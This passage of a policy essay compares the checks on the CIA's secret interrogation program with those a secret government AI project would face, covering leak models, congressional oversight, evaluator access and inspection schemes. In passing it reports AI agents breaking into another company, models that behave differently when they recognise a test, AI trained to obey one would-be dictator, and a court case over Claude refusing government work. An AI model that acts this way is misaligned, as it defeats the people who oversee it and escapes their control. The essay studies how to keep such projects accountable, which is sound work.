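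Weak norms also make it harder to object. Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, could tell the Pentagon that its interrogation methods were unlawful. But an engineer who thinks her project tested a model too briefly can say only that this is unwise, and her managers can answer that they have weighed the risk.

### Staff, and the machines that might replace them

AI researchers are better placed to refuse than CIA interrogators were, because their skills are in demand elsewhere. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract expire. But the employees could organize only because they knew about the work and could discuss it, whereas an engineer in a compartmented project could resign but could not circulate a petition.

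In 2026 a whole company, Anthropic, refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. The public learned about the dispute, which would have been much less likely in a fully secret project. But the refusal did little to limit what the Pentagon could do, because by 1 May eight other companies had agreed to supply AI for classified systems, as Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

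*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes a deeper problem. Even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, stall or talk. If AI systems can do the same work, a dictator no longer needs them. Developers could also train the systems to obey one person, perhaps without anyone else knowing.

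The reasoning about seizures of power also applies to smaller violations. The CIA program needed guards, interrogators, medical staff and pilots, and some of them complained. Software cannot do physical work such as shackling a prisoner, but it can read intercepted messages. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees in 1989. An agency that used AI to read messages and write reports could watch as many people with a far smaller staff, leaving fewer employees to object.

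One reply is that human refusal achieved little at the CIA, so losing it might not matter much. Developers could also train a model to refuse illegal orders and test it on thousands of examples before anyone relied on it, which no agency can do with its staff. Davidson and his coauthors recommend building in such refusals. This works only if the customer accepts a model that sometimes refuses.

The Pentagon did not accept one, and a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in September 2026. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The court found it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse during active operations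 and that people might die as a result. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

The fear is legitimate, because a model that wrongly refuses an order in combat could get soldiers killed. But the ruling also gives companies a commercial reason to make the models they sell to the government refuse less often, including when refusal would be right.

### Opaque systems inside opaque agencies

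The law professor Ashley Deeks calls the combination of secret agencies and AI a "double black box" (Deeks 2025, *The Double Black Box*). The first box is national security decision-making, which classification hides from the public. The second is the AI system, whose reasoning may be unclear even to the people with access to it.

Suppose a classified model identifies a man as a terrorist courier and an agency detains him on that basis. An inspector general who gains access can find out what data the model received and how high it scored the man, but may not be able to find out why. When the CIA wrongly detained Khalid al-Masri, investigators could at least trace the error to an officer's judgment. With the model, the analyst can blame the software and its developer can blame the agency's data, and both may be sincere. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) summarizes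 a lecture in which Deeks warned that officials could avoid justifying their decisions because the systems are inexplicable as well as secret.

The second box, the opacity of the model's reasoning, matters less for some questions. An inspector can discover that nobody tested a model, or that a commander ignored its error rate, without understanding how the model reasons. Human decisions can be opaque too, especially when the officers involved leave the worst incidents out of their cables.

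Legal advice would probably be less reliable than it was at the CIA. In 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel accepted the agency's description of its own methods. A lawyer reviewing an AI system might have to rely on an agency that was itself relying on a contractor. Deeks expects government lawyers to have trouble tracing a model's training data, particularly when a company trained it. She warns, in a passage Patel quotes, that companies "could be careless or untruthful about the training data they use".

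Internal reviewers are also in a weak position. Patel writes that agencies' privacy and civil liberties offices have historically lacked the access and resources they need. The agencies' chief AI officers have to both promote the technology and make sure it is safe. This is a milder version of the conflict the CIA's contract psychologists had when they judged their own techniques. The Biden memorandum that President Trump rescinded had also required agencies to list their high-impact national security AI systems every year.

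### Congress

Members of Congress might not know which questions to ask. Deeks says they may be unable to tell why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or whether an intelligence report came from an AI tool. They may also have little desire to find out, since both parties regard AI as essential to competing with China.

Deeks proposes a law, modeled on the covert action statute, that would require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI and report them to Congress. Patel supports reporting but thinks it would be difficult in practice, because the covert action rules assume separate operations that somebody can identify and describe. A system that helps to run a battlefield may operate continuously, and Congress would have to define which of its many outputs count as decisions worth reporting.

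Control over spending gives Congress more power over a secret AI project than it had over a few secret prisons. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4 percent of American economic output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. That is more than the National Intelligence Program received in fiscal year 2024, so the government could not hide a project of that size in the intelligence budget without an obvious jump in the published total.

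But Congress funded the original Manhattan Project while almost none of its members knew what the money was for, and officials didn't brief even a few leaders until 1944. A modern project might need less public money anyway, because private companies have already paid for most of the data centers.

Congress also has to use its powers. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?* criticizes Congress for letting Section 702 expire on 14 June 2026 and for doing nothing while an unconfirmed acting director ran the intelligence agencies. This is an opinion article by a strong supporter of Section 702, but the example is relevant because the law lapsed in a fight over an unrelated voter-ID bill, when Congress could have been debating how agencies used the power.

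### The courts

An AI company is a much stronger plaintiff than a prisoner held in secret, because it has money and lawyers and knows what the government did to it. Anthropic won one of its two cases in 2026. According to Steptoe, the appeals court in the other case asked only whether the defense secretary's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favor because national security was involved.

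But companies sue to protect their own contracts and speech. People watched by a secret system usually do not know they are being watched and cannot prove it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government was certain or nearly certain to intercept their communications.

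Surveillance has one safeguard that the CIA's prisons lacked, a court whose judges can read classified evidence. Deeks expects the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to ask what data an AI system was trained on and how often it makes mistakes. Patel is less sure they would ask unless Congress required the government to tell them. She credits the court's declassified opinions with showing the public how some surveillance programs work and whether agencies followed the rules. But an agency doesn't need the court's approval to buy Americans' data from a broker, so the judges may never see how an AI system uses that data.

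### Foreign partners and the press

Foreign partners would be a weaker check on a secret AI project than they were on the CIA program. The CIA needed prisons in other countries, and it lost them when its hosts became nervous. An American AI project could operate entirely in the United States. It would still need advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan, but a chip supplier has little way of knowing how a customer uses them.

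Deeks is more hopeful about allies than this suggests. Allied forces that fight beside American ones, or share intelligence with them, can ask how an AI system works and withhold their help if the answer worries them. In her lecture she said that allies and other unconventional checks "can sometimes see behind a curtain of secrecy". She was more doubtful about treaties, because governments would struggle to enforce a ban on particular uses of AI.

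Reporters would probably learn that a large project existed, but finding out what it did would be harder. Released prisoners could describe the CIA's methods, and the photographs from Abu Ghraib shocked people who had ignored written reports. But a skipped safety test leaves nothing to photograph, and people harmed by AI surveillance may never realize it.

### Thirty thousand insiders or fifty

A secret known to fewer people should last longer, and the physicist David Grimes has tried to calculate how much longer. His model, published by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that every insider has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing the secret in a given year, and that one leak is enough. If *N* people know the secret for *t* years, the chance of exposure is approximately

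P = 1 − exp(−Npt)

The product *Npt* is the expected number of leaks. Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals and used the lowest result, about 4.09 in a million. He later corrected the formula for groups that grow or shrink (Grimes (2016), in *Correction*), but the leak rate and the results for groups of constant size did not change.

Imagine two secret AI projects that both last six years. One has 30,000 insiders, and the other has 50 because AI systems do nearly all the work.

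| Insiders | Expected leaks at the lowest rate | Chance of exposure at the lowest rate | Chance at the highest rate (2.45 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.74 | 52% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 0.0012 | 0.12% | 7% |

At the lowest rate, the larger project is more than 400 times as likely to leak as the smaller one. If Davidson and his coauthors are right that AI can replace most of a project's staff, replacing them would remove potential whistleblowers as well as people who could refuse.

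The percentages deserve little trust. The 52 percent comes almost directly from an assumption Grimes made about one of his three scandals, the NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 NSA employees had known about it for six years and that the chance of exposure by then was 50 percent, and he calculated the leak rate from those assumptions. His exact formula therefore returns 50 percent, and the simpler one used here gives 52 percent.

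*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) raises further problems. Grimes studied only secrets that came out, which tends to make leaks look too common. He also counted whole agencies as insiders when far fewer people knew, which makes each person look too discreet. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The three cases also have little in common, since one is the Tuskegee study, which was openly published. None of them was exposed by someone who had taken part in the wrongdoing.

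The CIA program suggests that the lowest rate is too low for a scandal of this kind. Even if 5,000 people had known about the secret prisons, the model would give only about an 8 percent chance of exposure within four years, yet newspapers learned of them sooner than that. One case isn't enough to establish the rate, and Grimes presents his figure as the most favorable one for people keeping a secret.

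The model also leaves out what happens after a secret is exposed. Hagen points out that people often ignore or disbelieve leaks, as happened with the Washington Post's first report on "stress and duress" interrogations in 2002. And the leaders of a project with 50 insiders would presumably choose loyal people, who would be less likely to talk than the average NSA employee.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

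Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued against this kind of concentration in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He wrote mainly about companies whose secrets a few government officials would also know, but his argument applies at least as well to a state project.

He begins by claiming there is a good chance of AGI before the end of the decade. Someone who favors secrecy for security reasons can agree and draw the opposite conclusion, because the sooner AGI arrives, the sooner foreign spies will try to steal it.

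Kokotajlo predicts that the developer will by default keep its first AGI secret for some months, with only a few teams, senior leaders and security staff aware of what it can do. Security is a good reason to delay releasing the model, since a responsible developer needs time to test a dangerous system. But the developer can disclose what the model can do without releasing it, as OpenAI did with its mathematics model in 2025.

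He expects leaders to extend the secrecy, for fear of a public backlash and faster competition, while they use the AGI to automate research and build stronger successors. The security argument for secrecy is strongest here, because an announcement would reveal to rival states that AGI was possible and might provoke them to sabotage the project. But secrecy can keep overseers uninformed without stopping spies. Soviet agents had penetrated the Manhattan Project while Harry Truman, as vice president, knew almost nothing about it.

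As a result, Kokotajlo argues, only a few dozen people would be checking whether the AI was aligned, that is, whether it reliably pursued the goals its developers intended. An equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. A defender of secrecy can answer that the government could give clearances to many more experts. America's two main nuclear design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, have long reviewed each other's work in secret. But more clearances would address Kokotajlo's concern only if leaders let in people who might disagree with them, which the CIA program's supporters avoided doing.

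He concludes that such a small group would probably miss or dismiss a dangerous fault that a wider scientific community might catch. One objection is that publishing a system's faults also helps attackers. That is a reason to withhold some technical details, but a much weaker reason to keep independent scientists from seeing safety test results.

Kokotajlo's last objection is that it would be unethical for a handful of people to gain enormous power and impose a risk on everybody else without asking. Defenders of a state project can reply that voters elect a president, unlike the head of a company, to make secret decisions on their behalf. This reply works for the kinds of decisions voters expect, such as choosing military targets. It is less convincing for building a technology that could replace most human work, because few voters knew they were delegating that.

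The argument depends on its forecast. If AI improves slowly, or several developers reach each stage at about the same time, outsiders will have longer to notice problems and a few months of secrecy will matter less. Informed people can also weigh the risks of secrecy and openness differently. Kokotajlo once thought openness was the greater danger because it would intensify the race, but he later changed his mind.

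### Where an AI project would be easier to check

The buildings of a frontier AI project would be hard to hide, but the work inside them could still be kept secret. A data center that draws one gigawatt uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Utilities and neighbors can notice it, and satellites can photograph it. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee town where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium, had about 75,000 residents in 1945, and most of its workers did not know what they were making. Today a secret project could also rent space in a commercial data center, where its work would look like any other customer's.

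The government also depends on private companies more than the CIA did. The Bulwark reports that when the Trump administration made Anthropic pull back its Mythos model in June 2026, NSA analysts who had been using the model to find weaknesses in classified networks lost access. By punishing its supplier, the government damaged its own work. Patel doubts that companies will use such leverage to restrain the agencies, because the companies are pressing the government to adopt AI and warning it against regulation.

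Civilian researchers may be a better safeguard than their employers. Chessen and Martell argue that knowledge of modern AI methods has spread too widely since 2017 for any government to restrict it. Scientists outside a secret project would therefore understand roughly how its systems worked and what could go wrong with them, whereas nobody outside the CIA had comparable knowledge of its interrogations.

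The greatest advantage over the CIA case is that independent reviewers can test an AI system. Nobody could ethically run an experiment on the CIA's prisoners, but a reviewer with access to a model can give it thousands of cases with known answers and count its mistakes, even if nobody can explain them.

Suppose an agency claims that its model is 99 percent accurate at telling terrorist couriers from other people. The agency uses it to scan the records of a million people, 100 of whom are couriers. The model flags 99 of the couriers and 1 percent of everybody else, or 9,999 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred of the people it flags is a courier. A reviewer could work this out in an afternoon, whereas Senate staff needed years to check the CIA's claims of success against its cables.

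Tests have limits, because some models can recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently. A test also cannot show whether the agency had the legal authority to scan those records. And it helps only if the reviewer has access to the model and can report the results to someone who did not build it.

The checks on a secret AI project would probably work better than the CIA's did if the project kept relying on several competing companies and thousands of civilian researchers, and let independent reviewers test its models. They would probably work worse if it moved into a closed facility, replaced most of its staff with AI and took its legal advice from one office. It would then face weaker rules than the CIA did, have no host countries that could withdraw their cooperation, and have very few people left who could object. Such a project could also do lasting harm within months,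 whereas leaks, lawsuits and nervous allies took about four years to wear down the CIA program.

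## Which arrangements can keep a secret program answerable?

The CIA program can serve as a test for proposed safeguards. A safeguard is worth having if it would probably have prevented some of the abuse, or ended it sooner, without revealing information the government had good reason to keep secret. Some familiar proposals do badly because versions already existed in 2002.

### Public rules and published interpretations

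One proposal is to keep operations secret but make the rules public. The torture statute was a public rule, but lawyers could interpret its key word, "severe", in ways that approved what it prohibited. A public list of permitted methods, like the Army Field Manual, leaves much less room for interpretation. If Congress had applied the manual to the CIA in 2002, a lawyer could have approved waterboarding only by claiming that Congress had no power to forbid it. Jay Bybee did make that claim, but it was among the weakest parts of his opinion. The drawback of a public list is that prisoners can read it and prepare, a risk the armed forces already accept.

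Even a specific rule fails if the government can override it in a secret opinion, as it did with the 1978 surveillance law. Publishing legal interpretations would make this harder. The Justice Department withdrew Bybee's general opinion on torture soon after it leaked. If the department had been required to publish the opinion within 90 days, Bybee would have had to defend it before the Senate confirmed him as a judge.

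Publishing that opinion would have done little harm, because it described no operation. The companion opinion, which approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah, would have been riskier to publish. The government could have removed his name, but al-Qaeda could still have used the opinion to train its members to resist the techniques. Removing the techniques too would have repeated the problem with Daniel Levin's 2004 opinion, whose readers could not tell that the government still considered waterboarding lawful.

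Since 2015, Congress has required the government to review significant opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and publish as much of them as practicable. In 2013, Edward Snowden had revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under a secret reading of the Patriot Act. Condon notes that a judge had let the government keep that reading secret in 2012, holding that the government's alleged bad faith in misleading Congress was irrelevant.

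Lawyers could avoid a rule requiring them to publish their legal reasoning by giving advice orally. But CIA officers wanted written approval because it protected them from prosecution. Congress could therefore let senior officials cite a legal opinion in their defense only if the Justice Department had published its reasoning. Applying this condition to junior officers would be unfair because they have no say over what the department publishes.

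### The ban on classifying crimes

Existing rules forbid classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Officials who knowingly break these rules can lose their jobs. The rules applied throughout the CIA program but had no visible effect.

The ban on classifying information to conceal a crime depends on motive, so the CIA could always answer that it was protecting a host country. The ban is also hard to enforce because only people with access to the information can tell that its classification conceals a crime, and they have to complain to other executive officials. In 2011 J. William Leonard, who had run the office that oversees classification, filed a complaint against officials who had classified a document he considered harmless, but his successor rejected the complaint.

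A rule based on findings would be easier to apply than one based on motives. It could require an agency to publish a summary, without names or places, whenever its inspector general found that staff had exceeded their authority. Under such a rule, the public could have read about the CIA's mock executions and threats with a power drill in 2004 instead of 2009. The rule would have revealed less about the approved techniques, because the Justice Department had declared them lawful.

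### Inspectors and legislators

If the CIA's inspector general had automatically received every cable and recording, instead of waiting for the program's managers to come to him, his staff could have seen in August 2002 that interrogators were waterboarding Abu Zubaydah far more than the Justice Department expected. If his office had kept its own copies of the videotapes, the CIA could not have destroyed the only copies. Giving a few more investigators access would have added very little risk.

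An inspector general can only report and recommend. The CIA's director can block an investigation by the agency's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the intelligence committees within seven days. The president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

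Legislators have more power than inspectors, if they know what is happening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies gaps in the covert action law. The president can keep notice limited to the Gang of Eight beyond 180 days by stating that extraordinary circumstances continue. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the intelligence committees in a "timely fashion", which the law does not define. Patell and Guest suggest setting a deadline for this later notice, abolishing the extension beyond 180 days, and notifying the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action could amount to a use of force.

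Notifying more members of Congress probably would not have stopped the CIA in 2002, when fear of another attack was greatest. But Congress passed a ban on the techniques about a year and a half after the full committees learned of them. If the committees had learned earlier, and lawyers with security clearances had helped members read the legal opinions, Congress might have passed a ban sooner, although the president could still have vetoed it.

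If 100 more legislators and staff knew a secret, the chance that one of them would expose it within four years would be about 0.2 percent at the lowest leak rate in David Grimes's model, which he built from past scandals, and 9 percent at the highest. The usual objection to telling legislators is that they leak, and they may be less discreet than the people Grimes studied, but the CIA was itself talking to journalists.

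### Whistleblowers and expiry dates

Some CIA employees complained to the inspector general. A 1998 law also let them take an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees, but only through the inspector general and the head of the agency. That route nearly failed in 2019. An inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after the Office of Legal Counsel decided that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress received the complaint only after the inspector general told the committees that it existed.

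A direct channel to cleared committee staff would avoid this obstacle. CIA employees could have used it to inform ordinary committee members years before the president announced the program. A mistaken or malicious employee could use it to spread a secret, but only to people with clearances.

Secrecy can also have a time limit. Under the 2009 order, officials must set a date or event for declassification, usually within 25 years. Agencies must then release historically valuable records unless an exemption applies. On that schedule, the 2002 legal opinions would have been due for release at the end of 2027, when many of the officials responsible would have retired. A five-year limit on keeping legal opinions and rules of conduct secret, with longer protection for names and places, would have required those officials to answer for the opinions much sooner.

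A shorter limit might also have worried interrogators who were counting on permanent secrecy. But it cannot restore destroyed records. It also needs an outside body to approve extensions, because an agency with something to hide will ask for one.

### A safer design for a state AI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers similar safeguards for a project in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this. She says there are four priorities but lists only three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to make smarter-than-human AI systems behave as intended. It should also remain able to abandon the race to AGI if it cannot build AGI safely, and plan from the start for what happens once AGI exists, including how to avoid provoking an attack.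 She also proposes seven safety features.

| Safety feature | What the project would do | Closest parallel at the CIA |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Report dangerous capabilities quickly and protect staff who dissent | Managers discouraged officers from putting legal doubts in writing |
| Pause protocols | Let technical staff halt a training run | Headquarters overruled interrogators who wanted to stop |
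| Board oversight | Get civilian experts' approval before training or using major models | The Justice Department's lawyers approved the techniques alone |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Separate the people who estimate risks from those who manage them | Contractors judged the results of their own techniques |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and plan for crises such as theft or an internal power grab | None |
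| Verification project | Develop ways to check compliance with an AI treaty | The CIA kept the Red Cross away from its prisoners |
| Automated research plan | Limit what AI systems may do in research, with more oversight as they speed it up | None |

Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list. Staff could also dissent through a procedure modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement. A representative could argue the case so that the employee stayed anonymous.

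Existing law might not protect these employees. Contractors who report a danger to public safety must show that it is "substantial and specific", which is difficult when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress consider requiring only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

Under one proposal, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once, but keeping it paused would require approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. The proposal acknowledges that a spy could abuse this power, though quick review of each stop would limit the damage. At the CIA, a similar rule would have let the chief interrogator halt the questioning of 'Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri instead of threatening to quit.

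The technical team would have to persuade a supermajority of the board that each major stage, such as using a new model inside the project, was safe enough before it began. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models far more advanced than today's, so following her rules would probably mean stopping. A government that believes it is in a race may refuse to stop.

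Congress would give the board binding authority, which the physicists who advised on using the atomic bomb in 1945 did not have. But the board would judge only whether a model was technically safe. The paper sets this limit to keep the board from becoming too powerful, and treats the concentration of power in the project itself as beyond its scope. This leaves a large gap if the worry is another program like the CIA's interrogation program, because the board could correctly find a surveillance model technically safe while an agency used it to break the law.

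### Reassuring rivals

Foreign governments might attack an American project if they expected it to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not destroy or subjugate its rivals even if AI made this easy. Rivals would have little reason to believe an assurance alone, so Patell and Guest consider signals that would require the United States to sacrifice something.

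The simplest way for a government to signal good faith is a public promise that would damage the country's reputation if broken. It could also spend money now or commit to spending it later, but an aggressive government would gladly pay, because it has the most to gain from being left alone until it is ready to strike. A fourth kind of signal is a deposit that the government loses if it breaks its promise. All of these could fail if AI made the country so powerful that it no longer cared about the losses, or if a new president had different intentions.

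A public promise also restrains a government only if somebody can find out that it is false. Few people could do that when the White House said in 2003 that the United States treated its prisoners humanely.

Some of the measures Patell and Guest propose would therefore help Congress as well as foreign rivals. They suggest giving Congress a larger role in decisions to strike first, and banning "waived" status for secret programs that develop AI-derived weapons. That status lets the defense secretary restrict reports to a few leaders and staff of the relevant committees. The United States could also appoint officials with a record of restraint, and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave. But new rules for AI weapons might convince rivals that such weapons are coming.

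Stronger commitments would make an attack harder to carry out. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, which could seize the chips if the United States attacked a rival, or it could build weapons that fire only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and think the government is very unlikely to accept them today. They are more hopeful about modest measures, because rivals may already doubt that AI will bring a decisive advantage.

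### Bostrom's alternative to a state project

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that a government could leave AGI development to companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy, rather than build AGI itself. The host government would regulate the companies and could block unsafe products, but would commit not to nationalize them. Bostrom hopes investors would defend the companies' property rights, and rival countries would rather buy a stake than race to build AGI themselves.

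He also argues that this would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person owns everything. A national project scores about 0.96 even if every American has an equal share, while world stock ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the stock figure measures wealth better than control. In one of his examples, founders could receive shares that carry 1,000 votes each.

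Bostrom would spread data centers across several countries, partly so that foreign governments could seize them if the United States broke its commitments. Host countries had similar leverage over the CIA. But each additional data center would give spies another place to steal a model. Listing a company on the stock market doesn't prevent it from doing secret government work. Boeing was listed while its subsidiary Jeppesen allegedly planned flights for the CIA.

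### What outside evaluators have seen so far

Until recently, AI companies often let outsiders test a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because a model can do harm during training or internal use, and testers who see only the finished version can't see how the company monitors it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

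Anthropic has gone further toward keeping that promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs the company's approval to publish.

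Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators should see it and publish their conclusions. This is a sensible compromise that a government could also use. But METR, an independent evaluator, cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. At the CIA, excluding privileged information would have kept evaluators from reading the legal opinions that permitted the interrogation program.

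OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model from different stages of training.

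Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

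Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but concludes that it falls short of the September promise. The terms he quotes bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The same rule would have barred the CIA's inspector general from reporting an interrogator's account of an incident missing from the cables, unless the agency confirmed it or the inspector general could establish it independently. But Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would at least know that information was missing. OpenAI also may not remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

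The evaluators may also lack independence, because the companies choose them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for an evaluation by Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. These arrangements are also voluntary, and an evaluator without a security clearance could not keep evaluating a model once it moved to a classified network.

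### Inspecting a site without learning its secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, offers a more formal way to reconcile inspection with secrecy. Inspectors routinely visit plants that member states have declared. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council votes to stop it within twelve hours.

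The host country protects its secrets through a procedure called managed access. While inspectors monitor vehicles leaving the site, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors will see inside. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of entering all of them. It may also limit chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. The host must let inspectors inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

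Managed access would have suited a CIA prison well, because the agency could have covered its equipment and hidden its officers' identities while a doctor spoke privately to each prisoner. But no country requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and American law lets the president refuse one that he thinks may threaten national security.

An AI agreement could copy the idea of answering a narrow question without revealing anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could report how much computing power a training run used, or how many chips it connected, while keeping the model and its data private. Auditors might also test a model without direct access to its weights. The main technical difficulty is that a government could tamper with chips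 it holds, and O'Gara and colleagues think protecting them requires further research.

Chemical inspectors also have an easier job than AI inspectors would, because they know a nerve agent's structure and can test for it. The same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and nobody can tell which just by looking at the weights. An AI treaty would probably have to limit computing power or require tests of what a model can do. Developers could get around a fixed limit on computing power by finding more efficient training methods.

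### Undeclared projects and inspections that leak

A rival would need to believe that the AI systems it knows about comply with a treaty and that there are no others. Patell and Guest think verifying the second claim might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the country. Syria shows how misleading a country's declarations can be. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors oversaw the destruction of the weapons it declared. International investigators later found that its forces had used sarin in 2017. After the government fell in 2024, the treaty's inspectors estimated that Syria could have more than 100 chemical weapons sites, several times the number it had declared.

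AI chips may be easier to track than chemicals. A few companies dominate their production, and O'Gara and colleagues note that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. Governments could register each one when it leaves the factory. But a register would miss smuggled chips and any that a country made in secret, and better training methods could let a small hidden project achieve what now takes a large one.

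Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a national laboratory outside the secret project develop detection methods, such as monitoring energy use. The laboratory's staff would need less strict clearances and could work with other countries. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider an internationally monitored halt much safer than an American national project. But their list of roughly 400 research questions includes how to monitor even the computing power that governments know about.

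Inspections can also reveal too much. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government. An AI inspector might not need hidden equipment to collect secrets, because an improved training method can be simple enough to remember. If the method spread, the inspection would help more countries build the systems that the treaty was supposed to limit.

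Inspectors could reduce this risk by using instruments that hide everything except the result. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began developing devices to measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a green or red light. They never put the devices into routine use. Each side needed to be sure that the other had not rigged the light and that the instrument was not secretly recording the measurements. An AI inspection device would have to give both sides the same assurances.
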